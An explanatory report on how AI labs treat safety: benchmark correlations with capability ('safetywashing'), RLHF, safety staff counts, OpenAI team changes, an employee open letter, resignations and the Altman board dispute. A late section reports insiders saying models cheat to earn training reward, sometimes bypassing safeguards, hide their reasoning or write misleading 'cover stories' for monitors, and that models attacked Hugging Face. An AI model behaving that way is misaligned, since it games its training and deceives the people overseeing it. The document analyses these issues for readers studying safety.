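ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

In this formula, n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If both lists rank five models in the same order except that the top two are swapped, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, or 90%. Identical rankings give 100%, unrelated ones about 0%, and reversed ones −100%. Ren and colleagues call anything below 40% low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

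| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats people of different groups alike | 33.2% |
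| TAP jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to defeat its safeguards | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. A company could raise its scores on these by training a bigger model and then announce the result as progress on safety. The negative figures at the bottom are more worrying, because more capable models tended to do worse on those benchmarks.

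Tests with similar names can relate differently to capability. Knowing what is ethical correlates positively with capability, but behaving ethically in a text-based adventure game had a correlation of −49.9%. For calibration, which means being as confident as one's accuracy justifies, the result depends on the formula. The Brier score averages the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, so lower is better, and it depends on accuracy as well as calibration. A model that is always 90% confident and is right 90% of the time scores 0.09. One that is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time scores 0.24, though both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration alone.

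Ren and colleagues say safetywashing happens because people assume that anything from a safety team is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe capability work as safety work to win grants. Ren and colleagues also criticize Google DeepMind for reporting one half of a bias test called BBQ as a safety result. The text in that half contains the answer to each question, so it mostly tests reading comprehension. Scores on it had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

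### Objections and later tests

A safety property can matter even if it improves with capability. A doctor who knows more medicine will probably make fewer fatal mistakes, and patients are right to care about that. Ren and colleagues would reply that labs will make models more capable anyway, so safety researchers should work on problems that greater capability won't solve. This is a good argument about priorities, but truthfulness is still part of safety.

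Some benchmarks are also used to test safety techniques. Researchers on scalable oversight, who look for ways to supervise AI that knows more than they do, use hard science questions from a benchmark called GPQA to test whether a technique such as debate helps a non-expert get the right answer from a given model. Better models score higher on GPQA, but that is little evidence of whether the technique helps. Ren and colleagues accept that testing with the same model each time would solve this problem in principle. They doubt the rule will last, because researchers have dropped such rules before once a benchmark became popular.

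The correlations don't prove that capability causes the safety scores either, because companies with the most chips may also do the most safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, since TruthfulQA scores had a 69.7% correlation with capability even among base models, which haven't yet had the training that turns them into chatbots. A bigger limitation is that Ren and colleagues left out areas with no established benchmarks, including research into models' inner workings, the second-largest category in the labs' own papers. Their alignment benchmarks also measure whether people like a model's answers rather than whether a powerful model has dangerous aims.

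Later studies support the warning about labels but make the division between safety and capability look less clear. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ agreed more with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) re-examines the *Safetywashing* data and finds that many of the benchmarks with low capability correlations are only weakly correlated with each other, apart from three jailbreak tests, so removing capability doesn't leave a single quantity called safety.

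The correlation between safety and capability scores also depends on which models are tested and how they are scored. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Across 20 models, overall accuracy on safe and unsafe records had a 71% correlation with a general knowledge test. For recognizing safe records alone, the correlation was only 16%, though it had been 85% when Wang and colleagues tested just nine models. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of 21 models on the benchmark's headline score. *Safetywashing* tested 26 models, which is therefore enough to trust its very high correlations but not the exact order of its middling ones.

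Scores on tests of how models behave seem to depend less on capability than scores on tests of what they know. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how inclined models are to act dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity, and reports a correlation of only about 10% between safety and general ability. If that holds for newer models, labs can't count on making models safer just by making them more capable.

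### Training from human feedback

The largest category of the labs' safety papers, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is also the hardest to classify. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second one rates highly. Christiano and colleagues, including Dario Amodei and Jan Leike, introduced the method for modern AI systems in 2017.

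A language model without RLHF continues the text it receives. If someone asks it how to boil an egg, it may produce five more cooking questions. After RLHF it will usually answer. The same training makes it better behaved, so a lab can't easily get the safety benefit without the commercial one.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published two months after ChatGPT appeared, Christiano (2023) defended his reasons for working on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. He wasn't persuaded that the research had done more harm than good, but he didn't think it was automatically beneficial, and he warned against a "vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* quotes his description of RLHF as a "basic solution", meant to help researchers move on to harder problems. RLHF works only as well as people can judge the answers. They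 may approve of a computer program with a hidden flaw, for instance, so more advanced AI will need methods such as debate.

Christiano also argued that RLHF didn't yet matter much to companies' income, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. A critic commenting on his post found this very confusing so soon after ChatGPT's success. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft, that its effect was comparable to an extra $10 billion or so of investment in capability research, and that most of its success came from RLHF. But ChatGPT also had a newer underlying model than GPT-3 and a free, simple chat page, so it is unclear how much of its popularity was due to RLHF.

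Another commenter thought the team that built ChatGPT, which specialized in reinforcement learning, would have developed RLHF or something equally good without help from safety researchers. If so, Christiano's work did less to speed up AI than the critic thought, but it also did less for safety, because the companies would have had the same method anyway.

*Safetywashing* suggests a stricter test of whether a method improves safety more than it improves everything else. RLHF probably passes this test for reducing offensive answers, since more capable models aren't necessarily more polite. The case is harder to make for honesty. Ren and colleagues found that chat models had 11.5% higher calibration error on average than base models, so the chat models' confidence was a worse guide to their accuracy. Chat training often includes more than RLHF, so other parts of it may be responsible.

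The category of 31 papers includes both routine improvements to RLHF and attempts at the harder methods that Christiano wanted RLHF to lead to. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to concentrate on the routine improvements, which bring earlier and more certain benefits. By Christiano's reasoning, the harder methods hold most of the remaining safety value and do the least for current products.

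## How many staff work on safety, and what employees want

The number of people a lab employs to work on safety is a more direct guide to its priorities than its papers are, since a large team that keeps models from helping hackers may publish nothing while a small research group publishes every month. But the best public headcounts come from former employees and outsiders, who define "safety" in very different ways.

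### Counting the safety staff

In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that April, said the company had lost nearly half of its AGI safety staff within months, going from about 30 people to about 16 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). These staff researched how to prevent future, much more powerful systems from causing a catastrophe. Kokotajlo's figures exclude the staff who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing products. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record but did not give a different figure in the statement Fortune printed.

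Rohin Shah and two colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in August 2024 that their AGI safety and alignment team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. Together, these increases would nearly double a team in under two years, although doubling a small team doesn't take many people.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates the size of the safety teams at all three labs in full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one. For technical safety, it gives Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. These figures are meant to cover only teams that work full-time on safety or interpretability. The analysis adds 10 people each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind for governance, which includes policy work. The estimates are the author's "intuitive guess" after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research.

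These figures are probably too low. A reader was surprised by how small the Anthropic and Google DeepMind teams were, and the author agreed that the estimates might miss recent growth and people who work on safety some of the time. One commenter put Google DeepMind's team at more than 40. Another noticed that the author kept revising old estimates upward and suggested the current ones might need to rise by 50% to 100%. That would give the three labs roughly 130 to 170 technical safety researchers instead of 85.

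*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column (Olson, 2026), gave a much larger count and estimated that the people keeping AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* summarizes the count as about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, or 3.4%. Mentat gives roughly 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI. If those figures belong to the same count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 between them.

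| Count | Who counts as safety staff | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2024 | People working on AGI safety | No figure | No figure | About 16 |
| *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Full-time technical safety and interpretability teams | 40 | 30 | 15 |
| Mentat, on Olson's column of March 2026 | Full-time safety staff, with no further definition | No figure | No figure | About 200 |

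The two counts of OpenAI's safety staff, 15 and then 200 about a year later, probably differ mostly because they define safety staff differently. Someone who builds a filter to block requests for bomb-making instructions could easily be among the 200 but not among the 15. Mentat points out that the 3.4% figure doesn't distinguish between alignment research, attacking models to find their weaknesses, moderating users and writing policy.

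The size of the companies' workforce is also uncertain. In July 2026 LinkedIn listed 26,259 employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, more than twice the total that Olson used for four companies in March. The 373 safety staff would be 1.4% of this larger workforce, rather than 3.4%. The companies were hiring, and Mentat mentions a report that OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff during 2026, but more than doubling in four months would be extraordinary.

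Safety's share of total staff also depends on how many salespeople a lab has. Suppose a lab employs 5,000 people, including 1,000 researchers, 100 of whom work on safety. Safety then has 2% of the staff but 10% of the researchers. If the lab hires 1,000 people to sell its models, safety's share of staff drops to 1.7%, even though the lab's research hasn't changed. Epoch AI, a research group, studied the labs' job postings and found an increase particularly concentrated in technical roles that help clients deploy AI. It also warned that postings are a poor substitute for staff counts. A team with 20 open roles may be large and growing, or may barely exist yet.

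*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the number of technical safety researchers across the field has grown by 21% a year, to about 600. A commenter thought capability research was growing by 30% to 40%. If both figures were right, the number of safety researchers per capability researcher would fall by roughly a tenth every year. But safety research has probably grown faster than 21% a year, because the estimate assumes that every organization has always had its current number of staff. For example, it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. The author acknowledged that this assumption makes the early figures too high.

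The three labs' 85 people are about 14% of the 600 technical safety researchers, similar to the labs' small share of safety papers at machine learning conferences. Even if the true figure for the labs is twice as high, most technical safety researchers work elsewhere.

### The safety teams OpenAI reorganized

Between May 2024 and July 2026, OpenAI closed three teams concerned with the long-term effects of AI and changed the structure of a fourth.

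| Team | Its job | What happened | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Find ways to control AI far more intelligent than people | OpenAI formed it in July 2023 and dissolved it in May 2024 | The work would continue across its research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Advise on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | OpenAI closed it in October 2024, when its head, Miles Brundage, left | It supported Brundage's decision to do policy research outside the industry |
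| Mission Alignment | Promote the company's mission among staff and the public | OpenAI formed it in September 2024 and disbanded it in February 2026 | This was routine reorganization at a fast-moving company |
| Preparedness | Assess whether models pose catastrophic risks, and design safeguards | OpenAI divided responsibility among senior staff in July 2026 | The team still exists |

The dispute over Preparedness is about what counts as a team. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it at the end of July, a few weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face. The Next Web repeated the story, then added OpenAI's denial a day later and admitted that it should have asked for comment first. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), nobody disputes that different people now lead the work on biological risk and on cybersecurity, and apparently no one lost a job. OpenAI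 says the leaders for each subject, including AI self-improvement, report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

Constantin's main worry is that no single team now has a complete view of the risks, though OpenAI's reply implies that Jain does. Either way, the number of people assessing catastrophic risks may not have changed, so the reorganization is poor evidence that OpenAI cut those staff.

There is a reasonable case for spreading safety specialists around a company, because someone who works alongside the engineers training a model is likely to hear about a problem earlier than someone in a separate department. A separate team, on the other hand, can set its own research agenda and has a leader who can argue for chips. Outsiders can also more easily notice when it shrinks. But Superalignment was a separate team and still struggled to get compute before it was disbanded.

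Some of Superalignment's researchers moved to teams where they could continue similar projects, Kokotajlo told Goldman. Several others went to Anthropic, a competitor. Jan Leike, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Todor Markov were there by July 2026. Kirchner and Markov were two of the eight people Goldman named among the more recent departures. Counting only OpenAI's staff would show these moves as losses to safety work, though the field as a whole may have lost very little.

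Other labs were also setting up safety teams. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists a new alignment and safety group at Meta with five people. In July 2026, at least ten Meta employees with alignment, safety, preparedness or AI security in their job titles signed a public letter, so either the group grew quickly or the first estimate was too narrow.

### Worry about risk is different from safety work

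Staff counts show how many people a company employs to do each kind of work, not how many employees are worried about AI or would like to work on safety if they could. An engineer may fear a catastrophe and still prefer to build models, and a safety researcher may do the work only because the problems are interesting.

Some lab employees who worry about the danger of AI don't work on safety. Jacob Coxon, for example, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about that danger. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reported that Coxon had spent the previous three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Pretraining is the most basic kind of capability research. Two current Anthropic employees publicly confirmed some of Coxon's claims, according to Fortune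 (2026). One was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, so on this point a capability researcher and a safety researcher agreed about the risk.

The best-known first-hand account of ordinary work at a lab, *Reflections on OpenAI*, is more relaxed. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build OpenAI's coding agent Codex, published it in July 2025 after about a year at the company. He thought safety was a bigger part of OpenAI than its critics supposed, with many people developing safety systems. Most of the work he saw addressed practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm, political manipulation, biological weapons and attacks on chatbots through hidden instructions. Some people worked on the risks of power-seeking AI or an intelligence explosion, but these weren't the main focus.

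That fits the headcounts rather well, since a company can have around 200 people working on safety in a broad sense and a much smaller group working on the risks that Superalignment studied. French-Owen's experience was mostly of shipping a product, and his team built Codex in seven weeks. His account is one person's view of a company that tripled in size during his year there, and it predates the security incidents of 2026.

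*Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024, about how AI might go wrong and what to do about it. They were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, testing models from the outside, and governance research. Some thought that supporting the leading AGI companies had been a mistake, because it led to a race. The interviewer chose people partly for seniority and variety of opinion, and partly because they were easy to reach. Everyone invited already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so the answers are a useful guide to disagreements among safety experts, but not to what a typical engineer at a lab thinks.

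Much larger surveys ask AI researchers in general for forecasts, rather than asking lab employees what work they would prefer. *Big Picture AI Safety* cites one by the research group AI Impacts with 1,714 answers on when human-level AI will arrive. There is little evidence on how many lab employees would choose safety research if it offered the same pay and prospects.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

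"Pacing the Frontier", a letter from July 28, 2026, is the largest public expression of employees' views on the speed of AI development. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort on automated AI development that would build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Their two main reasons were that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition makes companies and countries unwilling to slow down alone.

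The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder described them as asking for the ability to do so if necessary, and noted that they disagree with one another. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this was good drafting because people could sign without sharing a particular view of the danger, or even believing that the time to slow down would come.

The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first evening, 1,224 the next day, and 1,324 by August 2, when Willison (2026) wrote about it. Mowshowitz quotes a breakdown by Andrew Trask, who compared the first evening's signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn.

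| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign the letter as OpenAI's and five times as likely as Google DeepMind's. This is some evidence that concern is more common at Anthropic, or at least easier to express there. The exact percentages are less reliable, because many employees may not have seen the letter on its first day, and because the Google signatures include at least one from Google Cloud, while the LinkedIn total is far too small to cover all of Google.

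The 96% of employees who didn't sign didn't necessarily disagree with the letter, since most people never sign open letters, whatever they think of them. The signatories were unusually senior. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

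The letter is a poor measure of dissent because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Their employees weren't defying the company by signing, and some may even have felt that they were expected to. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, withheld their names, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. They apparently didn't want colleagues or future employers to see their names, although some people dislike publicity for reasons unrelated to work.

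Support for a way to slow down extended beyond the safety teams. At least five OpenAI signatories gave job titles in pretraining, including a lead for pretraining systems. Others worked on reinforcement learning, robotics, recruitment or sales. We can't tell from the list what fraction of signatories worked on safety, because many gave no title and others wrote only "Member of Technical Staff", which could mean almost any kind of research or engineering.

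Seventy of the first 1,134 signatories also left comments, and the ones Mowshowitz quotes vary widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that the world must coordinate to slow down. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for it. Another OpenAI employee, Vie McCoy, opposed stopping but thought recent events showed that alignment needed more resources than people had believed. Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, said he used to wish that big training improvements were easier to find but now half wished they were harder to find.

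McCoy comes closest to saying how a lab should divide its effort, but wanting an employer to put more into alignment is different from volunteering to do the work. Gao and Ball want outside coordination, which a lab could support without moving any staff or chips to safety.

Lab employees also sign letters about issues other than safety. Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed one urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The pacing letter had about 550 signatures from the same two companies on its first evening. The comparison is rough because the military letter had more time to collect signatures, but it suggests that surveillance and autonomous weapons worried these employees at least as much as the speed of AI research did.

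### Fears about unreleased models

By November 2026, some insiders had gone from asking for a way to slow development in the future to doubting whether their companies should release the next models at all. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic told Mills (2026) that many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. Axios published the report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, on November 24.

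The sources gave two technical reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by bypassing safeguards. The second is that models are showing less of their reasoning, which Pachocki also reported. Sources said some of the most advanced models hide it completely or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

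They disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix the problems. Others wanted the companies to keep frontier models for internal use, perhaps selling products built with them, and some wanted to stop training new models entirely.

Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This is a strong objection to the second idea, since the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased at the time. Anthropic also said that its responsibility begins in training and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

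Researchers and other employees also told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Several thought their leaders were out of touch with how serious the risks had become. The fear about profit is understandable, since both companies planned to go public at valuations in the trillions, as Mills had explained in September in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (2026). They needed a steady supply of better models to justify those prices.

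Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, and it's unlikely that Mills was relying on one disgruntled group. But they are a tiny part of two companies with some 16,000 employees on LinkedIn, and some of them worked elsewhere. People who are alarmed also have more reason to talk to a journalist than people who think things are under control. The report is good evidence that a serious argument was under way, but it doesn't establish whether "many employees" meant 5% of the research staff or half of it.

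The report does fit a pattern in the year's coverage. In February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described warnings from experts, including people responsible for policing the models' safety. In August, a source in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) spoke of "real concern internally" among researchers after the Hugging Face attack. The warning from Coxon, a pretraining researcher, came a month later. An insider quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) put the risk above 10% within a decade and said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

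Worry seems to have spread beyond the safety teams, or at least become easier to admit. Some of the change may be in press coverage rather than in the labs. Coxon's post had 159 million views, which gave any journalist covering AI a reason to look for frightened employees.

Kokotajlo has also seen some of these debates, because employees invite him back to speak about his research. In Mills's September report, he described a continuous process of "conflicted feelings", with people asking whether they should stop and whether they were the good guys. Employees who attend a talk by a prominent critic are presumably more conflicted than most. But their questions are about whether to continue at all, and someone could ask them every week while still training models.

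### Pay, status and influence

Worried employees may stay in capability research because it pays well. Competition for talent in 2025 pushed pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). Curi doesn't compare capability and safety researchers' pay, so it's unclear whether moving to a safety team would mean a pay cut. But researchers who are paid this much to improve their companies' models would give up a lot of money by leaving.

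Kokotajlo, a critic who had already left OpenAI, told Goldman that people there whose main concern was AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized" in 2024. He also thought that incentives and majority opinion shaped which views seemed reasonable inside the company, so he wasn't surprised when employees concluded that humanity would benefit if their own lab won. Safety may have gained standing since then. OpenAI's head of safety and its chief scientist both signed the pacing letter.

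Progress in safety can also be harder to measure. Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, wrote in support of the letter that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters. A pretraining researcher can check whether a change makes a model better at predicting text. Ambitious people might understandably prefer problems where progress is easier to measure, but this is a guess about their motives, and Dotiwalla chose to work on safety.

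High pay also gives worried researchers some power. Curi reports that the best researchers are so scarce that they can challenge executives in public. An OpenAI investor said that chief executives must prioritize safety and accept regulation to keep them. Researchers and other employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and a bill on independent audits in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized.

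It is hard to say how much employees influenced this. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's policy positions depend on what it sees in its own technology. People close to the labs said executives were also responding to a political backlash and wanted to shape regulation because they now expected some. OpenAI also limits what it tolerates from employees, and at the start of October it fired three for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

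If Curi is right about where this influence comes from, it belongs mostly to the people a company needs to build better models. A pretraining lead who threatens to quit puts the next model at risk, whereas a safety researcher who quits may not delay it at all. This somewhat supports the commenter who told Remmelt Ellen that it matters whether worried people take jobs at the labs. It also means that a count of safety staff can miss some of the employees with the most power to make a lab more careful. So far, though, that power has most clearly affected lobbying and political donations, and there is little public evidence that it has moved many people or chips into safety research.

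## What former employees, witnesses and internal documents say

Since 2024, quite a few insiders at AI labs have described, in resignation posts, private memos and court testimony, what happens when a safety team asks for something and its managers refuse. Staff counts and open letters reveal little about this. But each insider saw only part of a company, and many had reasons to make it look better or worse than it was.

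### Why people left OpenAI

The best-known resignation statement is from Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team. When he left in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) also quoted him as saying that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time, until they reached a "breaking point". He told the remaining staff that he believed they could change the culture and was counting on them to do it.

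Few people knew more than Leike about how OpenAI treated alignment research, and anonymous sources later supported his account, telling Kahn that Leike's team was short of chips. But Leike was also a manager whose requests the company had turned down. Such managers usually think the company has its priorities wrong, and sometimes the company is right to refuse.

Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, had given the opposite message when he announced his departure a few days earlier. He called OpenAI's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and was confident that it would build AGI that was both safe and beneficial. Fortune (2024) noted that he also endorsed Altman and the other top leaders by name. Yet six months before, Sutskever had voted to fire Altman after compiling a long case against him. He may have changed his mind or preferred to leave on good terms. The engineer Calvin French-Owen,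 who also gave a favorable account of safety at OpenAI, had no such history of opposing Altman, but he built products and saw less of the safety teams.

Others left for different reasons than Leike. Daniel Kokotajlo said he resigned in protest after losing confidence in the company. Another former employee wrote in an online discussion of the departures that untrustworthy leadership was a significant factor in their decision to leave, but bad safety policies were not. Someone can think a company tests its current models properly and still not trust its executives with much more powerful ones.

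Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 after six years. McKay's *Senior OpenAI Policy Leader Miles Brundage Departs the Company After Six Years* gives Brundage's main reasons as growing constraints on publishing his research and a wish to be an independent voice on AI policy. Brundage also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. He added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. His statement was about the whole field, so it could be true even if OpenAI put more into safety than its rivals did.

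### People who left Anthropic and Google

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 with a public letter and planned to study poetry. According to Global News, he was proud of his work there and had achieved all he hoped to, but he feared that the "world is in peril" from AI and several other connected crises.

Sharma also wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". In the passage PC Gamer quotes, he saw this in himself, in society and in Anthropic, where people "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". PC Gamer took him to be hinting that Anthropic might be straying from its principles in order to compete. Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics", which is fair. The letter gives no example of a decision that went wrong, so it is hard to tell whether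 Sharma meant a rushed release, a refused request for chips or just the ordinary compromises of working for a company. It is some evidence that commercial pressure reaches Anthropic's safety staff, but it doesn't show how often that pressure prevails.

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic seven months later, he warned about the danger of AI itself. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in May 2023, also distinguished the dangers of AI from his employer's conduct. He wrote that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers without considering the effect on Google, and that Google had behaved responsibly.

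Some safety specialists are joining OpenAI while others leave. In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its head of preparedness, and Altman said the hire would help him sleep better, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

### The memos behind Altman's firing

OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. The private documents from the dispute are mostly about whether people could trust him, and only partly about safety. In April 2026 the New Yorker published an 18,000-word investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that drew on two sets of these documents. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* reprints many of the investigation's main passages.

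Farrow and Marantz examined two sets of documents. One is a case against Altman and Greg Brockman that Sutskever, then a board member, built from about seventy pages of internal messages. He was so afraid of Altman that he sent it as disappearing messages. The other is the notes that Dario Amodei kept while he worked at OpenAI. Farrow and Marantz found no single conclusive piece of evidence in either set, but they describe an accumulation of alleged deceptions, many of them minor, such as offering the same job to two people. The allegations include that Altman misled colleagues about safety requirements. Sutskever concluded that a workplace where the chief executive behaved like this was unlikely to produce a safe AGI.

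Amodei's most specific complaint is about the assist clause, OpenAI's promise to help a safety-conscious rival that was close to building AGI. While OpenAI was negotiating Microsoft's 2019 investment, he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with this clause at the top, and Altman agreed to it. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. Amodei says Altman denied the provision existed, even though Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

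If Amodei is right about the contract, OpenAI gave an investor a veto over one way of keeping its best-known safety promise about a year after making that promise. The contract could settle that part of the dispute, whatever either man remembers of the conversation.

Leike, speaking to the New Yorker under his own name, called the creation of Superalignment "a pretty effective retention tool". He complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that his team had far less than the promised 20% of compute. Four people put its share at 1 to 2%. Murati told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. This supports the only one of Kahn's sources who said the shortage had existed from the start. OpenAI disputes the researchers' related claim that it kept its better chips for work that made money.

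Leike also described an episode from February 2024, when news broke that Altman planned to raise trillions of dollars for chips. Altman told staff he had "looped in" the safety teams. Leike wrote to him and urged him not to give the false impression that the effort had approval.

In OpenAI's early years, executives discussed what colleagues called the "countries plan", which would have made governments compete to fund the company. Page Hedley, who worked there at the time, was aghast at the idea of selling such a destructive technology to a leader like Vladimir Putin. The executives dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting. Hedley thought the risk of losing staff always mattered more to Altman than the risk of a war between great powers. Brockman says he was never serious about the plan. Hedley's account describes an early example of the power that Curi found among star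 researchers in 2026.

Mowshowitz, a longtime critic of Altman, considered the investigation mostly fair but thought it presented some incidents as more suspicious than they were. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) noted that Sutskever and Amodei both later founded their own AI companies.

### Why the directors thought honesty was a safety issue

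Tasha McCauley, who sat on the board from 2018 until Altman's return, linked his honesty to safety in a recorded deposition for Musk's lawsuit. The nonprofit's directors were supposed to oversee the company, but they depended on its chief executive to tell them what was going on. She testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. They expected the stakes for AI safety to get much higher.

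McCauley said Altman had failed to tell the board that OpenAI was about to launch ChatGPT. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about this lack of communication. Altman also allegedly lied to one director by claiming that McCauley wanted to remove Helen Toner from the board. Toner had published a paper that implicitly criticized OpenAI's safety policy.

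Murati also criticized Altman, saying in recorded testimony that he would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). But she wanted him to stay as chief executive, and pressed the board for a fuller explanation, because she feared that OpenAI would fall apart. Most of the staff's reaction could be explained by a similar fear, or by worry about money, since the firing came during a tender offer, a chance for employees to sell their shares. TechCrunch reports that the board reversed itself as staff sided with Altman and Microsoft worked to restore him. We therefore can't infer much from his return about whether employees thought he had been careful enough about safety.

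After the New Yorker article, Altman wrote a blog post, which AIChief quotes. He said being "conflict-averse" had caused great pain for him and OpenAI. He also said he wasn't proud of how he had handled the conflict with the old board, and he apologized to the people he had hurt. An aversion to conflict could explain why he told people different things even if he had no plan to weaken safety, but it wouldn't have made the information any more useful to the directors.

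OpenAI never released a report from the inquiry it held after Altman's return. Altman told the New Yorker that he believed all the directors who joined later had received oral briefings on it. An anonymous person with direct knowledge called that claim an "outright lie".

### The GPT-4 release in India

The clearest specific example in these accounts is Microsoft's release of a version of GPT-4 in India, through its search engine Bing, before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. TechCrunch counts this among the red flags that led to Altman's firing.

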